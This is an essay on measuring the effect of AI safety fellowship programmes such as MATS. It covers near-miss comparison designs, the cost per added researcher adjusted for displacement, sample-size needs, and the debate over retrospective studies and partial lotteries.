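The Research on Research Institute (RoRI) tested the Dutch and American results on more than 100,000 applications to 14 programmes run by six funders. It found the Matthew effect again but little robust evidence that failure helps. According to RoRI's *Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’ in science*, the near misses' higher citation rate is probably a selection effect, because people who lose are more likely to apply again if their research has gone well in the meantime. Removing the weakest winners cannot fully correct for this, since there may not be enough equally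 successful winners left to compare with the near misses. One of the public reviewers of the full paper, *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, thought the benefit of failure appeared at only one of the six funders. An AI safety programme would make a similar mistake if it compared only the fellows and near misses who were still in the field.

The replication also shows how much of an award's apparent success can come from selection. Across all applicants, 26% of those who won early funding later won further funding from the same funder, compared with 15% of those who did not. Among applicants close to the funding line, the figures were 20% and 18%. This effect is much smaller than the one Bol and colleagues found in the Netherlands, so a funder should be careful about applying the Dutch estimate to its own programme. However, most of the 14 programmes had no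 strict cut-off, which makes their near misses harder to identify.

Other studies also find that early awards do more for a scientist's funding than for the work. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* (2026) found that British winners later raised more research income but overall did no better on other academic measures, although women who won gained more citations and influence than women who did not. *The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* found no added output among Russian medical researchers. Its author pooled the Russian results with studies from four other countries and found a small benefit, but attributed it to prolific young scientists increasing their lead as they matured, with or without a grant.

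### Measuring the topic

These studies show whether winners got jobs, money and citations, but rarely what they worked on. Wang and colleagues did check whether the near misses had changed research direction, but only as a possible reason for their better papers. They found a slight tendency to move into fashionable areas, but it did not explain why the papers were better.

One way to measure a scientist's topic is to compare the text of their papers with the text of the grant. *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research* does this for scientists with clean-energy grants from the US Department of Energy and NSF. After receiving the money, they published work closer to the grant's topic than similar scientists did. The shift was largest for ARPA-E, an energy agency that explicitly tries to attract newcomers. But the funded scientists had chosen to apply for clean-energy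 money, and some were probably moving toward the topic already. Applicants who narrowly missed funding would make a better comparison because they had applied too.

Relabelling can easily distort a comparison of texts, so citations may be a safer guide. *Research funding landscape analysis and effects of targeted funding for societal challenges* sorts papers into topics by how they cite one another, then compares how often each grantee published on a topic before and after the grant. Because scientists move between topics anyway, it subtracts the change seen after grants with no set topic.

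A funder could combine either measure with a near-miss comparison:

effect on topic = (T₁ − T₀ for winners) − (T₁ − T₀ for near misses)

An award's effect can be estimated by comparing winners with near misses on the share of their papers that address the funder's problem, before the award and after it has ended. Suppose the share rises from 10% to 50% for winners and from 10% to 35% for near misses. The award then accounts for 15 percentage points of the winners' increase, and the other 25 would have happened anyway. Someone who doesn't know who won should decide which papers count, because a judge who wants the programme to look good may be generous to its fellows.

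Many students have no earlier papers, so T₀ would have to come from the plans in their applications. Applicants exaggerate their interest in a funder's problem, but winners and near misses have the same reason to do so, so much of the exaggeration should cancel out when the two groups are compared.

### What one added researcher costs

Once a funder has a comparison group, it can estimate what it pays for each researcher the programme adds to the field:

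cost per added researcher = cost ÷ (N × (p₁ − p₀) × (1 − d))

N is the number of fellows, p₁ is the share who end up in the field, and p₀ is the share who would have ended up there without the award. The displacement rate, d, is the fraction of fellows brought into the field by the award who took the place of someone equally good, who then left the field.

Take a programme that supports 100 fellows at $40,000 each, for a total of $4 million. Eighty end up in the field, but 60 would have got there anyway. Half of the remaining 20 took posts from equally good people who went elsewhere, so the field gained 10 researchers at $400,000 each. Dividing the budget by the 80 placements would give $50,000. The result changes a great deal with the assumptions:

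| Would have entered anyway (p₀) | Displacement (d) | Researchers added | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 50% | 20 | $200,000 |
| 60% | None | 20 | $200,000 |
| 60% | 50% | 10 | $400,000 |
| 70% | 50% | 5 | $800,000 |
| 60% | 80% | 4 | $1,000,000 |

Applicants who narrowly missed selection can be used to estimate p₀, but most of the evidence about d has to come from employers. Thomas-Walters suggests asking hiring managers, when they hire a fellow, who the other finalists were and what they would have done if the fellow had not applied. AI safety has far more fellows than openings, so many of these managers could probably have hired someone else.

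Ignoring displacement is especially risky in a near-miss study, which compares fellows with applicants who narrowly missed selection, because the two groups may compete for the same jobs. Suppose that without the programme, 70 out of 100 future fellows and 70 out of 100 near misses would have found work in the field. If the fellowship helps fellows win ten posts that near misses would otherwise have taken, 80 fellows and 60 near misses end up employed. The study would find a 20-point effect, although the field still has the same 140 people. Employers may have hired more quickly because the programme had screened candidates for them, but that is worth much less than 20 new researchers.

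### How many people a study needs

Small programmes cannot learn much from one cohort. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% level of statistical significance, an evaluator needs roughly this many people in each group:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)] ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

Detecting the difference between 60% and 80% takes about 80 people per group, and detecting the difference between 70% and 80% takes about 290. A discontinuity design needs more because it also has to estimate a separate straight line on each side of the cut-off, and a few unusual people can tilt these lines. If scores are evenly spread, fitting the lines roughly quadruples the numbers, to about 320 and 1,160 per group.

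Many programmes take 30 people or fewer, though MATS made 126 offers for the summer of 2026. With 30 people in each group, a simple comparison would miss a 20-point effect about six times in ten. A programme may work well even if the result is not statistically significant, so the evaluator should report the range of effects that fit the data.

Even an imprecise estimate can be useful. With 80 people in each group and observed shares of 80% and 60%, the true difference could plausibly be between 6 and 34 points. In the $4 million example, if half of the added people displaced someone, each additional researcher would cost between about $240,000 and $1.3 million. That range is wide, but it excludes the $50,000 estimate from counting placements.

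Programmes could get larger samples by pooling their records. If each contributed the five fellows closest to its cut-off and the five nearest misses from every round, 16 rounds would provide 80 people in each group, and 58 rounds would provide 290. Because reviewers' standards vary between programmes and over time, aligning people by their distance in rank from the cut-off, as Bol and colleagues did, would be safer than combining raw scores.

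Pooling would also show what happened to near misses who joined a different programme. About a fifth of the fellows in Clay's data had done more than one programme. If most people who narrowly miss MATS go to another fellowship, comparing them with MATS fellows measures how much better MATS is than its competitors, and MATS might look ineffective even if fellowships in general work well. But a pooled study estimates an average effect, so it could fail to detect a weak programme if another is strong.

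### The dispute over comparison groups

Ryan Kidd, one of the leaders of MATS, disputed much of Thomas-Walters's argument. He said that MATS mainly tries to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, and that it does not expect every hire to depend on the programme. This is a reasonable aim, since getting someone into the field sooner counts as steering. But as Thomas-Walters replied, an evaluator can measure this effect by comparing how long fellows and narrowly rejected applicants take to get their first job in the field.

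Suppose the share of fellows working in the field is 20 percentage points higher than the share of near misses at 18 months, and the gap closes steadily over the next two and a half years. The average gap over that period is 10 points, so 100 fellows contribute 25 extra years of work. If the programme costs $4 million, each extra year costs $160,000, or $320,000 if half of the extra work displaces someone else's. Any lead before 18 months would lower these figures. A funder that thinks the next few years are critical might be willing to pay this, but it should know that the increase is temporary and the field will end up no larger.

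Kidd argued that the most important results of a fellowship, such as new organisations, take 6 to 18 months to appear, which is a long time to wait if AI may match human abilities within a few years. He worried that an experiment would put weaker fellows with the best mentors in the meantime. These are serious objections to randomising a whole cohort, but they have little force against a retrospective study, which does not change anyone's placement. MATS has been running since late 2021, so many of the outcomes such a study would need have already happened. A short timeline also makes it worse to keep running a programme that adds few researchers.

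A retrospective study would be cheap. Much of the information is on LinkedIn or in published papers, and paying 80 near misses $50 each to answer a survey would cost $4,000, or 0.1% of the budget in the example. The programme would need a proper legal basis for using old application scores, and could ask future applicants for permission on the application form. A retrospective study is easy to manipulate, because a programme could run the analysis privately and release the data only if the result was favourable. To prevent this, the evaluators should publish their definitions and methods before anyone looks at the outcomes.

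Mentors, who volunteer their time, are another obstacle to experiments. Kidd said the best mentors want to choose their own fellows and are scarcer than good applicants. A programme that assigned fellows at random might lose them. But mentors would often accept more applicants than the programme can take. For summer 2026, MATS mentors ranked 189 applicants they would accept, so if all 126 offers went to people on those lists, 63 acceptable applicants received no offer. MATS could track those applicants without interfering with any mentor's choice.

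Someone who has rated hundreds of applicants for ML4Good raised a different problem. In a group of 15, the best three participants may achieve more than the other 12 combined, but a near-miss study covers the weakest people admitted. Thomas-Walters answered that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. She may be right, but a fellowship that brought one exceptional researcher into the field a year earlier could still be worth more than one that redirected several average ones. A near-miss study is therefore a better guide to whether a programme should grow from 60 places to 70 than to whether it should exist. To estimate its effect on the strongest applicants, a programme could follow those it accepted who couldn't attend because of visa problems, although there would be few of them and the visa problems might also affect their later careers.

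Some evaluations exist but are not public. Kidd said that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS's impact in detail several times. He thought its staff might evaluate the programme better than independent evaluators could, because judging AI safety work requires technical knowledge and experts disagree about whether even some widely used methods make AI safer. This is a good reason to have specialists judge the value of the research, but finding out whether a narrowly rejected applicant now works in the field takes much less expertise. A funder choosing between grants may also be satisfied with evidence that doesn't isolate a programme's effect. While its evaluations stay private, other donors cannot check them and other programmes cannot learn from them. Kidd supports the idea of an independent evaluator for the field and said he would fund one if he had no conflict of interest.

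For future rounds, a partial lottery would give stronger evidence than a retrospective study. RoRI describes schemes in which funders enter near misses and narrow winners into a random draw. A fellowship could admit its clear favourites as usual and draw lots only when a mentor cannot choose between two applicants. If 30 mentors did this in each of three rounds, the programme would have 90 winners and 90 losers, enough to detect a 20-point effect. Because chance alone would separate the two groups, this design would need a smaller sample than a discontinuity design.

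The draw would probably lower the quality of those selected only slightly. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher's early and later ratings of 60 junior people in AI safety. Individual ratings often changed by more than a point out of ten, and the two people who did best had first been rated "somewhat above average" and "below average". Some people consider it unfair to let chance decide who gets a place that could shape a career, though applicants would know the rules in advance. One suggestion is to give the losers a certificate saying they had qualified for the draw. This would soften the disappointment and might help them find a job, but it would also give them part of the fellowship's credential, so the study would measure only what the rest of the programme adds.
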